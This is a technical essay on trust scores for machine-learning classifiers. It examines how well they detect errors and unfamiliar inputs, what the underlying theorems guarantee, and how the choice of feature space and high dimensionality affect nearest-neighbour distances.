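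A nearest-neighbour classifier can repeat almost all of a network's errors when its distances are measured inside that network. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then classified test images by the labels of their 30 nearest training images in the layer before the output. For their deepest network, the neighbours' prediction matched the network's almost 100% of the time. A trust score uses the nearest image of each class, not a vote among 30, so the result doesn't carry over exactly. But if the nearest image's label matches the network's prediction for 990 of 1,000 images, at most 10 predictions can score below 1, even if the network has made 200 errors. Finding the other errors would depend on differences among the scores above 1.

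### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A classifier in use will sometimes meet an input that belongs to none of its classes, or that resembles nothing it was trained on. One would want a low score for such an input. The worked example, again without the stray, shows why a ratio of distances may not give one:

| Input | Predicted class | Distance to nearest training point | Trust score |
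|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5,0.5), among the A points | A | 0.71 | 9 |
| (−3,−3), on the far side of A | A | 4.24 | 2.67 |
| (3,3), midway between the classes | A or B | 2.83 | 1 |
| (100,100), remote from both | B | 133 | 1.05 |
| (5.5,5.5), among the B points | A | 0.71 | 0.11 |

The input at (3,3) is a borderline case, and the one at (100,100) is unlike any of the training data, but their scores are nearly the same. An input very far from both classes is almost the same distance from each, so the ratio is close to 1. A reviewer can't tell from the score whether to choose between A and B or to reject both classes.

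There is a limit to how far a high score can mislead. Let $d$ be the distance from the input to the nearest point of the predicted class, and $D$ the distance from that point to the nearest rival class. The distance from the input to the rival class can't exceed $d + D$, so

$$\text{trust score} \le 1 + \frac{D}{d}$$

A score of 3 therefore guarantees that $d$ is at most half of $D$. *MACEst* (2021) describes a large trust score as a sign that similar training points are close by, and hence that epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of relevant data, is small. The inequality shows only that they are close relative to the gap between the classes. If that gap is wide, an input can be far from all the training data and still score well. The point at (−3,−3) scores 2.67, although it is three times as far from the nearest A point as any two A points are from each other.

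The plain distance to the nearest training point of any class easily separates these cases. It is 2.83 for the borderline input and 133 for the remote one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends such distances as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, since confidence should fall as an input moves away from the training examples. But plain distance misses the errors that the trust score is good at finding. The first and last rows of the table have the same distance, 0.71, although one prediction is sensible and the other is almost certainly wrong.

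A score based only on distance can also reject inputs that the model handles well. *TRUST-LAPSE* (2022) gives the example of a model that recognises spoken digits, which should still be trusted on digits from a different collection of recordings but not on other spoken words. The paper found that most existing scores were affected by the change of recordings as well as the change of content.

A score can combine the two kinds of distance. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (De Bie, Lucic and Haned, 2021) adapts the trust score to models that predict a number, such as a shop's sales. Its score falls as the input's average distance from its nearest training examples grows, and also as the prediction moves away from those examples' true values. An input far from the training data therefore scores badly even if the prediction matches its neighbours' true values.

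### Tests on out-of-distribution inputs

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The network often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. The clothing had significantly lower trust scores than the digits. They also ran a separate outlier detector, and the images it flagged had an average trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the others. They conclude that the trust score is a good proxy for detecting such inputs. It did better than softmax confidence here, but an average so close to 1 is also what geometry would lead us to expect for inputs unlike the training data, and an ambiguous digit could easily get the same score.

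Rajendran and LeVine mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers from SVHN and measured how well each score ranked the familiar images above the unfamiliar ones. With equal numbers of each, the average precision was 0.816 for softmax confidence, 0.833 for the trust score and 0.970 for ALICE, their own score. They say softmax performed poorly and the trust score succeeded, but the two differ by only 0.017. ALICE's average precision fell to 0.500, which is chance, without its estimate of how unusual the input's distance from each class is. De Bie and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that the trust score tracks errors caused by distribution shift better than other errors, but these figures support it only weakly.

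Lahoti and colleagues ran a similar test on tables of data. They trained classifiers on one group and mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar records in the test set. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar records | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wines | Red wines | 0.25 to 0.81 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| US heart patients | Patients from other countries | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
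| White law students | Black law students | 0.61 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.68 |
| Men in census data | Women | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.42 |

The ranges cover different classifiers, but the confidence column leaves out random forests, for which Lahoti and colleagues used a separate uncertainty measure. The trust score was steadier than confidence on the wines, where a neural network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar reds. But the trust score never performed well, and on the census data it was worse than chance, so women tended to get higher scores than men. This is probably because the classifiers were predicting income and most women in this dataset had low incomes, so their records would lie well inside the low-income class. In that case, a high score is not necessarily a fault, because a prediction about an unfamiliar person can still be right.

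### Tests of error detection under distribution shift

It is often more useful to know whether the score finds wrong predictions on shifted data than whether it recognises the data as unfamiliar. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, tested this on 59 pairs of training and test sets. They include digits from different sources, corrupted CIFAR-10 images, office objects photographed in different ways, wildlife photographs and product reviews. Chen and colleagues computed trust scores from the logits and set the threshold on unshifted data. The table gives the average F1 score for finding errors, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best:

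| Test data | Softmax confidence | Trust score | Self-training ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.467 | 0.496 | 0.881 |
| Office objects | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.767 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.872 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.796 |
| Product reviews | 0.420 | 0.414 | 0.426 |

The trust score outperforms softmax confidence on three of the five. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a different network architecture, the ranking reversed on all five, although most of the differences were small. Neither score is consistently better across the five.

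The ensemble does much better on most of these tasks, but it also uses the unlabelled test inputs, along with the original data, to train several new models. It flags a prediction when most of the new models disagree with it, trains them further on the labels they chose for the flagged inputs, and repeats the process. Like the trust score, it looks for disagreement with a second classifier, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a classifier can repeat the original model's mistakes. Their second classifier adapts to the new data, whereas the trust score keeps using the old training points. The ensemble needs a batch of new inputs and time for training, so it can't replace the trust score when each prediction has to be checked as the input arrives.

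The F1 scores also depend on the threshold. A threshold that suits a model with 10% errors may flag far too few predictions when a shift raises the error rate to 50%, even if the ranking is still good. Lahoti and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting error AUROC. On their four shifted tasks, each with four kinds of classifier, the trust score beat the classifier's own uncertainty measure six times, lost nine times and tied once. It won all four comparisons on the wine task and lost all four on the census task. On the wine task with a neural network, for example, the error AUROC was 0.71 for the trust score and 0.57 for softmax confidence.

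### Monitoring a classifier in use

Jiang and colleagues also suggest using trust scores to monitor a classifier for distribution shift. One could record the scores on ordinary held-out data and raise an alarm if the scores on incoming data start to differ. This differs from finding individual errors, because a change too slight to see in one score may be clear across thousands.

The paper proposed the idea but did not test it, although Delaney and colleagues cite it as a finding. There appears to be no published test of a trust score as a continuous shift monitor, though recent work comes close. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) monitors streams of corrupted CIFAR-10 images after calibrating on 20 to 50 clean ones, but it tracks the entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, rather than a trust score. Gogulapati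 tested ShiftGuard only on clean data and warns readers that its name does not mean it has been shown to detect shift.

The evidence on single inputs suggests that a trust score alarm should respond to rising scores as well as falling ones, since the women in the census data scored higher than the men. It also suggests that the alarm can't be the only safeguard, because some shifts change the right answer without changing the inputs. If a bank tightens its definition of a risky loan, the applications may look exactly as they did before. The model's predictions will still match the labels of nearby training examples, even though those labels are out of date.

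## What the theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems. Theorems 1 to 3 show that, with enough training data, the filter finds the region where each class is concentrated. Theorem 4 compares the classifier with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the input. The two classifiers must disagree if the trust score is low enough, and agree if it is high enough. None of the theorems covers softmax confidence, so we can't use them to tell whether it is better or worse than the trust score.

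### The region behind the high-density set

Until now, the high-density set has been a list of training points that survived the filter. In the theory, that list is an estimate of a region. Let $f$ be the density of one class, which is high where its examples are common and low where they are rare. The true high-density set is

$$H_\alpha(f) = \{x : f(x) \ge \lambda_\alpha\}$$

where the level $\lambda_\alpha$ is just high enough to leave out a share $\alpha$ of the class. Statisticians call such a region a density level set. For example, suppose a class has one feature with values between −2 and 2, and its density rises in a straight line from zero at either end to a peak at 0. For $\alpha = 0.25$, the high-density set runs from −1 to 1, because a quarter of the examples lie outside that stretch.

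The filter never computes a density, but sorting points by radius amounts to the same thing. A standard estimate of the density at $x$ is

$$f_k(x) = \frac{k}{n \, v_D \, r_k(x)^D}$$

where $v_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions. A smaller radius always means a higher estimate, whatever $D$ is.

To say how good the estimated set is, the theorems use the Hausdorff distance. For every point of either set, measure the distance to the other set, then take the largest of these distances:

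$$d_H(A,B) = \max\Bigl\{\sup_{a \in A} d(a,B),\ \sup_{b \in B} d(b,A)\Bigr\}$$

Hausdorff distance is a strict measure. Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, point out that an estimate can overlap almost perfectly with the true region and still stray far from it in places. If the filter keeps a single outlier five units from the true region, the Hausdorff distance is at least five, even if the filter correctly keeps or removes thousands of other points. The trust score needs this strictness because one stray point can determine a nearest-neighbour distance. If two sets are within $\epsilon$ of each other in Hausdorff distance, the distances from any input to the two sets differ by at most $\epsilon$.

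### Data that fill the whole space

Theorem 1 applies to data that fill all $D$ dimensions of the feature space. The density must be continuous, and all the data must lie in a bounded region. Near the edge of the high-density set, a step of length $t$ away from the edge must change the density by roughly $t^\beta$ for some positive $\beta$. A large $\beta$ means the density is almost flat there, which makes the edge hard to locate. The high-density set also can't become arbitrarily thin anywhere.

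Jiang and colleagues describe these conditions as standard, but their printed formula for the density condition measures the distance $t$ from the set itself. Then $t$ would be zero everywhere inside the set, and the density just inside the edge would have to be constant. They cite Singh and colleagues, who measure from the edge, and presumably meant to do the same.

Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

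$$d_H \le C\left(n^{-1/2D} + (\log n)^{1/2\beta}\, k^{-1/2\beta}\right)$$

$n$ is the number of training points in the class, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the density and on $\delta$. The filter's $k$ must lie between a multiple of $\log n$ and roughly $n^{2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$. When $k$ is at the top of that range, the error shrinks at least as fast as the larger of $n^{-1/2D}$ and $n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

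The $n^{-1/2D}$ rate arises because the algorithm receives only $\alpha$ and has to estimate the density level from the sample, in which the share of points inside any region varies randomly by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The other rate, $n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$, would remain even if the level were known. Singh and colleagues show that no method can converge faster than this in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

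Both rates become very slow as $D$ grows. Halving $n^{-1/2D}$ takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about a trillion times as much in twenty. With $n = 50{,}000$, $n^{-1/2D}$ is about 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.76 in twenty. The theorem multiplies these values by an unknown constant, so they are not predicted errors.

The trillion is probably too pessimistic. The proof allows for a layer of width $w$ around the set to have a volume of only about $w^D$, like a ball of radius $w$. But the layer covers a whole surface, so its volume should be roughly proportional to $w$. Using that would improve $n^{-1/2D}$ to about $n^{-1/2}$ and leave $n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$ as the limiting term. With $\beta = 1$ and twenty dimensions, halving that term still takes about four million times as much data.

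### Data on or near a manifold

Theorem 2 gives a faster rate when the data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, since latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it. For a $d$-dimensional manifold, the bound has the same form with $d$ in place of $D$, so the leading rate becomes $n^{-1/2d}$. The theorem assumes that the manifold is bounded, has no edges, and doesn't bend too sharply or nearly touch itself, and that the density stays above some positive minimum everywhere on it. The algorithm stays the same and the user doesn't need to know $d$, because ranking points by radius gives the same order for any dimension.

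How much this helps depends on how small $d$ is. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it for several image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. The last column of the table applies the rate in Theorem 2 to their estimates, using the number of training images in an average class, since the filter treats each class separately:

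| Dataset | Training images per class | Estimated dimension $d$ | $n^{-1/2d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6,000 | 7 to 13 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| SVHN | 7,300 | 9 to 19 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 13 to 26 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 11 to 23 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 1,200 | 26 to 43 | 0.87 to 0.92 |

These dimensions are far smaller than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and the rates are much better than in Theorem 1, but they are still slow. Even with only two dimensions and 5,000 images per class, the figure would be 0.12.

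The true dimensions may well be higher. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the usual estimators underestimate the true dimension, by a wide margin when it is large. It also proves that for most networks the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, although the estimates often rise in the early layers. So in theory, a network's features should be no harder for the filter than the raw images.

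Real data may not lie on manifolds at all. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) describes statistical tests that reject a smooth, regular structure for the vectors language models use to represent pieces of text. For images, Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that each class may lie on its own manifold, separate from the others and with its own dimension. That would fit the trust score's theory, which lets each class have a different manifold.

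Theorem 3 adds noise. A share $1-\eta$ of a class's examples lie on the manifold, and the remaining share $\eta$ are scattered through the full $D$-dimensional space. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\eta$, the filter removes the noise and then trims the clean data. What remains is an estimate of the manifold's high-density set for a smaller share,

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha - \eta}{1 - \eta}$$

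Suppose 30 of 1,000 examples are noise and $\alpha = 0.1$. The filter removes 100 points, ideally the 30 noisy ones and 70 of the 970 clean ones, so $\tilde{\alpha} = 70/970 \approx 7.2\%$. The error rate is the same as in Theorem 2.

This works because the noise is spread thinly. A small ball of radius $r$ around a point on the manifold contains a share of the clean data proportional to $r^d$, but a share of the noise proportional to $r^D$. With $d = 2$, $D = 20$ and $r = 0.1$, the noise share is smaller by a factor of $10^{18}$, ignoring constants. Noise points away from the manifold therefore have few close neighbours and large radii.

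In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer called this the most realistic of the three settings. It realistically allows for stray examples, but requires all the others to lie exactly on the manifold. If every photograph contains a little sensor noise, none lies exactly on the manifold, and the theorem doesn't apply. The same reviewer thought the analysis was correct, but another could not follow all the proofs. The appendix gives only a sketch of the proof of Theorem 3.

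### Theorem 4 and its proof

Theorem 4 turns these results about regions into one about predictions. Let $a$ be the distance from the input to the true high-density set of the predicted class, and $b$ the distance to that of the nearest other class. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest Hausdorff error for any class. The theorem also needs an assumption about the classes, with a margin $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

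$$\text{if } \frac{d(x, M_i)}{d(x, M_j)} < 1 - \gamma, \text{ then class } i \text{ is more probable than class } j \text{ at } x$$

where $M_i$ is the true high-density set of class $i$. In other words, a class that is closer by a large enough factor must also be more probable. Write $\xi$ for the trust score, $h(x)$ for the classifier's prediction and $h^*(x)$ for the Bayes-optimal one. Then, with high probability and for large enough training sets,

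$$\xi < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon}{a + \epsilon}\left(\frac{b}{a} + 1\right) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \ne h^*(x)$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon}{b + \epsilon}\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right) \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h^*(x)$$

The proof takes only a few lines. The trust score uses distances to the estimated sets, and each of these is within $\epsilon$ of the true distance. The score is therefore lowest when the numerator is too small by $\epsilon$ and the denominator too large by $\epsilon$:

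$$\xi \ge \frac{b - \epsilon}{a + \epsilon} = \frac{b}{a} - \frac{\epsilon}{a + \epsilon}\left(\frac{b}{a} + 1\right)$$

The amount subtracted here is the same as in the theorem's first condition. If the score meets that condition, the two amounts cancel and leave $b/a < 1 - \gamma$. By the assumption, the other class is then more probable than the predicted one, so the Bayes-optimal classifier would not have made the same prediction.

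The proof for high scores swaps $a$ and $b$ and shows that the predicted class is more probable than its nearest rival. With three or more classes, the predicted class must also be more probable than all the others. The published proof assumes this without showing it, although the rival that looks nearest in the sample may not be the true nearest. A slightly larger allowance for $\epsilon$ would fix this.

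For a numerical example, let the input be 2 away from the predicted class and 1 away from the other class, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. The threshold is

$$1 - 0.1 - \frac{0.1}{2.1}\,(0.5 + 1) = 0.83$$

The true ratio is 0.5, and errors of 0.1 in the two distances keep the score between 0.43 and 0.58. Because this whole range is below 0.83, the classifier must disagree with the Bayes-optimal one. If it had predicted the closer class, any score above $1/0.83 = 1.21$ would have implied agreement.

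If the input is ten times closer to both classes, at distances of 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio is still 0.5, but the threshold drops to 0.4, so the guarantee no longer applies to a score near 0.5. The guarantee is useful only when the distances are large compared with the estimation error, and in high dimensions that error shrinks very slowly as the training set grows.

Nobody can calculate the threshold for a real prediction, because $\gamma$, $\epsilon$ and the true distances are all unknown. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) uses the theorem to motivate a method for building prediction sets. It restates the theorem with a single "data-dependent threshold", which is easier to read but doesn't show that the threshold differs from one input to the next.

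Unusually, the guarantee holds for every input and every classifier at once. The only randomness is in the training points that form the high-density sets. If those sets are accurate, the guarantee holds no matter how the classifier was trained, even if it was trained on the same data.

### When the closer class is not the more probable one

The assumption about the classes does much of the work in this proof, and it can easily fail. Take the class from the earlier example, with values between −2 and 2, and call it A. Class B has the same shape but is centred on 3, so with $\alpha = 0.25$ its high-density set runs from 2 to 4. Both classes have examples between 1 and 2. The table gives the trust score for a prediction of A, using the true regions:

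| Input | Trust score | Probability of A, classes equally common | Probability of A, A nine times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 80% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.6 | 0.67 | 40% | 86% |
| 1.8 | 0.25 | 20% | 69% |
| 1.9 | 0.11 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 32% |

When the classes are equally common, the closer class is always more probable, so the assumption holds for any margin $\gamma$. When A is nine times as common as the other class, it is the better prediction at 1.6 and 1.8 despite its low scores there, and the assumption holds only if $\gamma$ is at least 0.89. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee would then cover only scores below 0.11 or above 9.

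A class's high-density set depends on how its examples are distributed, not on how many there are. In small samples, the resulting bias can go the other way because a rare class may have no training examples near an input even where that class is probable, as *Nearest Neighbor Classification based on Imbalanced Data* (2022) notes. These two effects won't generally cancel.

Differences in spread can violate the assumption even if the classes are equally common. Suppose A's values lie between −1 and 1 and B's between 0 and 8, each with a peak in the middle. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the high-density sets run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 2 to 6. An input at 1.1 must belong to B, because A has no examples there. But the input is 0.6 from A's set and 0.9 from B's, so a prediction of B scores only 0.67.

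### Unreasonable decisions and wrong ones

Jiang and colleagues claim only that Theorem 4 shows when a classifier "is making an unreasonable decision", and such a decision can still be right. At 1.2 in the table, with equally common classes, A is the reasonable prediction and has a trust score of 4, but the true class is B one time in five. Predicting B there would be unreasonable, but it would be right in those cases.

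The Bayes error is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. With two classes, it is the average of $\min(p, 1-p)$ over inputs, where $p$ is the probability of one class given the input (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). In the example with equally common classes, the Bayes error is about 3%, and all the errors occur on inputs between 1 and 2.

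How much this limit matters depends on the task. Ushio and colleagues cite an error rate of 0.05% for one network on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, so the Bayes error there is unlikely to be much higher. On such data, disagreeing with the Bayes-optimal classifier is nearly the same as being wrong. The limit matters more when a bank predicts which customers will repay a loan, because two people with identical applications may behave differently. Kaur and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier as a sign of a correct prediction only if that classifier has a low error rate.

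### The gap between the theorems and the experiments

Theorem 3 requires $\alpha$ to be larger than the share of noise, so it doesn't cover the four large image datasets, on which Jiang and colleagues skipped the filter. Without the filter, if a fixed share of the data is noise, the Hausdorff error doesn't shrink as more examples are collected, because some noisy points will always lie far from the manifold.

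Without the filter, overlapping classes are a problem too. In the example with A and B, filtering leaves a gap between the high-density sets. With $\alpha = 0$, the sets cover −2 to 2 and 1 to 5, so every input in the table lies inside both. Both true distances are zero, and Theorem 4 offers no guarantee. In practice, the score then depends on which training points happen to be nearest. If A has a probability of 70% at some input, the nearest neighbour will belong to B about 30% of the time, even with unlimited data. For two classes with Bayes error $R^*$, Cover and Hart showed that the nearest-neighbour classifier's error approaches a value no higher than $2R^*(1-R^*)$, a result that *Extreme classification* (2026) restates. A Bayes error of 10% thus allows up to 18%.

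For clean images whose classes don't overlap, skipping the filter should do much less harm. But the theorem doesn't explain any success the score has there.

The choice of $k$ also departs from the theory. The error bound goes to zero only if $k$ grows with the sample size, but Jiang and colleagues kept $k$ at 10. With $k$ fixed, the guarantee weakens as the sample grows. For $\beta = 1$, the part of the bound that depends on $k$ rises from about 1.04 at 50,000 points to about 1.24 at five million, before multiplying by the constant.

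Jiang and colleagues describe the permitted range for $k$ as wide, which is true in two dimensions but not in twenty, the number they used for the reduced network features. For 50,000 points and $\beta = 1$, the range in two dimensions runs from about 11 to 224, ignoring constants and the logarithms in the upper limit. In twenty dimensions, the same calculation puts the upper limit at 2.7, below the lower one. The omitted factors might raise the upper limit above the lower one, but the range would still be narrow. The experiments on small tabular datasets come closer to the conditions of the theorems, since Jiang and colleagues did tune $\alpha$ there.

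## Choosing the feature space in which distances are measured

Two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixels if the dog has moved, although a trained network may represent them almost identically. Which training examples count as close therefore depends on the numbers that describe each input, and the same prediction can score above 1 in one feature space and below 1 in another. The definition by Jiang and colleagues allows any representation of the data. These are the usual choices:

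| Feature space | Two inputs are close when | Comes from the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | their recorded values are similar | No |
| PCA of the raw inputs | they agree in the directions where the data vary most | No |
| Autoencoder features | a network that learns to compress and rebuild inputs gives them similar codes | No |
| Features from another pretrained model | that model represents them similarly | No |
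| Penultimate layer (the one before the logits) | the classifier has extracted similar features from them | Yes |
| Logits | the classifier gives them similar class scores | Yes |

### Rescaling one feature

Suppose a bank's model predicts that a 40-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 will repay a loan. Its training data contain only two customers, a 41-year-old with an income of $58,000 who repaid and a 52-year-old with an income of $51,000 who defaulted.

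| Scaling | Distance to the customer who repaid | Distance to the customer who defaulted | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years, income in thousands of dollars | 8.06 | 12.04 | 1.49 |
| Age in years, income in dollars | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.125 |
| Both divided by their standard deviations (12 years, $20,000) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 2.45 |

Recording income in dollars reverses the result, because a $1,000 difference in income then counts as much as a 1,000-year difference in age. Standardising the features fixes the problem of units but makes the score sensitive to outliers. If a few millionaires among the bank's other customers raised the standard deviation of income to $200,000, income would contribute almost nothing to the distance and the score would rise to 10.8.

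A network, by contrast, learns in training how much weight each feature should have, which is one reason for measuring distances inside it.

Although pixels all share the same unit, *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) notes that even minor noise can change which images are nearest in pixel space, and uses the penultimate layer instead.

### Distances in many dimensions

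The standard reference on nearest neighbours in high dimensions is by Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* Let $d$ be the distance from a new point to a random data point. Beyer and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of data points and some fixed $p > 0$,

$$\text{if } \operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{d^p}{E[d^p]}\right) \to 0 \text{ as dimensions are added, then } \frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}} \to 1$$

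With many similar, independent features, the farthest training point is hardly farther from a test point than the nearest one. A squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. With $m$ features, the sum grows like $m$ but its random variation grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, so the relative differences between distances shrink as $m$ increases.

The effect is already strong at ten or twenty dimensions. In a simulation with a million evenly scattered points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, about ten times as far in ten dimensions, and four times as far in twenty. Since a trust score divides one of these distances by another, in twenty dimensions it could hardly be above 4 or below 0.25, and most scores would be much closer to 1.

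Scores close to 1 make a fixed threshold hard to set, but they don't harm a ranking by themselves. The ranking suffers when random differences in irrelevant features outweigh the useful ones. Suppose that, in one useful feature, an input differs by 1 from an example of its own class and by 5 from an example of another class. Now add $m$ irrelevant features whose values are independent random draws from a standard normal distribution. Each adds 2 to either squared distance on average, so the typical ratio is

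$$\sqrt{\frac{25 + 2m}{1 + 2m}}$$

| Irrelevant features | Typical ratio | Chance that the example from the wrong class is closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.46 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.06 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 41% |

Having many features is not a problem in itself. If every ten irrelevant features came with another useful one, the ratio would stay at 1.46 as features were added, and the chance of a mix-up would fall. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, Durrant and Kabán prove the converse of the 1999 theorem, that distances all become alike only if their relative variation vanishes. They apply it to data in which hidden variables generate the observed features.

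Low intrinsic dimension helps for the same reason, as it does in the manifold theorems. When Beyer and colleagues generated every feature from the same two random numbers, distances behaved like those in two dimensions, even with 100 features. But correlation alone was not enough. In another simulation, every feature was correlated with every other, yet distances became alike almost as fast as with independent features.

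Nearest neighbours also stay meaningful when the data form well-separated clusters, but only for inputs inside a cluster. For an input between clusters, which cluster is nearest can be as arbitrary as which point is nearest in data without clusters. This is a problem for failure detection, because many of the inputs a classifier gets wrong probably lie between clusters.

### PCA and autoencoders

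PCA with all its components only rotates the data and leaves every distance unchanged, so it can help only when some components are dropped. The components kept are the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that separate the classes. In a set of photographs, for example, the largest differences may be in lighting.

An autoencoder can capture more complicated patterns. Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST*, a worked example for the Alibi library, uses one to turn the 784 pixels of each digit into 64 features. The classifier under test is a separate model with no hidden layers, and it gets 88.6% of the test digits right.

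The example fits the trust score on the encoded training digits and scores the first 1,000 test digits, using the distance to the fifth-nearest training digit in each class. The five digits with the lowest scores are all misclassified, while the five with the highest are all clear 1s, probably because people write a 1 in much the same way, so its neighbours are very close and the score's denominator is small. One class can therefore have higher scores than another even if predictions of that class are no more reliable.

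Seldon also picks out digits with a softmax confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 but a trust score below 1, and finds that several of them were misclassified. Across two random splits of the data, predictions with high trust scores were typically right more often than predictions with high softmax confidence.

The autoencoder learns without labels or the classifier, so the check is fairly independent. But the test is easy, because nearest neighbours usually classify handwritten digits much better than a model that gets one in nine wrong. The example also has no comparison with raw pixels or PCA, so it doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributes.

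### The classifier's own layers

The penultimate layer is an obvious candidate because training has already separated the classes there. However, the results of Cohen and colleagues suggest that the labels of neighbours found inside a network tend to match its prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

A hypothetical classifier that is right on 940 of 1,000 images shows why this matters. As before, we flag every prediction with a trust score below 1:

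| Distances measured in | Accuracy of the neighbour classifier | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's penultimate layer | 94% | 6 of 60 | 5 of 940 |
| An unrelated model's features | 90% | 36 of 60 | 68 of 940 |

The unrelated model's neighbour classifier is less accurate than the penultimate layer's, but it is better at detecting the classifier's errors. When the flag is treated as a two-valued score, its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.76 with the unrelated model and 0.55 with the penultimate layer. Choosing the feature space with the most accurate neighbour classifier can therefore be a mistake.

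Long training can make the overlap nearly complete. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already classified all their training images correctly. The penultimate-layer features of each class moved towards their average, a pattern called neural collapse. According to *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026), the class averages also become equally far apart, the weights of the last layer line up with them, and the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest average.

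If the collapse were complete, every class would be a single point and no prediction could score below 1. Let $g$ be the gap between the two largest logits, $d$ the distance from the input to the predicted class, and $s$ the factor by which the last layer's weights exceed the class averages, measured from their common centre. If the last layer adds the same constant to every logit, then

$$(\text{trust score})^2 = 1 + \frac{2g}{s\,d^2}$$

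Softmax confidence already reflects the gap $g$, so the trust score would add only $d$, which indicates how typical the input is of its predicted class.

Real networks don't fully collapse, at least on new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not carry over to test images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Scores below 1 therefore remain possible. But a network that fits all its training labels will also have moved mislabelled images towards the class they were wrongly assigned, so the filter, which looks for isolated points, is unlikely to find them.

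Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much penultimate-layer distances add to softmax confidence on ImageNet. They compared the distance to training examples of the predicted class with the distance to training examples of any class. Used alone, the class-specific distance had an error AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher. When they combined each distance with softmax confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They conclude that softmax confidence already contains most of the information about how the classes are separated. The test used distances in the directions left over after PCA, not the trust score, so it supports the argument about trust scores only indirectly.

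Shin and Kim found that those leftover directions also contain information that softmax confidence lacks. Reducing the penultimate layer to its 20 main directions, as Jiang and colleagues did, may discard that information.

Gogulapati suggests a similar overlap as one reason adding a distance to softmax confidence didn't help on CIFAR-10. But the rank correlation between the two was only about 0.39, so most of the variation in distance was not shared with confidence. Gogulapati guesses that the unshared variation was mostly noise.

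The usefulness of the penultimate layer also varies between networks. On ImageNet photographs with simulated bad weather, Shin and Kim report these error AUROCs:

| Network | Softmax confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, a vision transformer | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/16, another vision transformer | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Logits can discard information that the penultimate layer contains. If that layer has 512 features and there are ten classes, the logits do not change along at least 502 independent directions in feature space, so distances between logits cannot reveal anything unusual in those directions. Logits can keep all the information when there are more classes than features, as is common on ImageNet.

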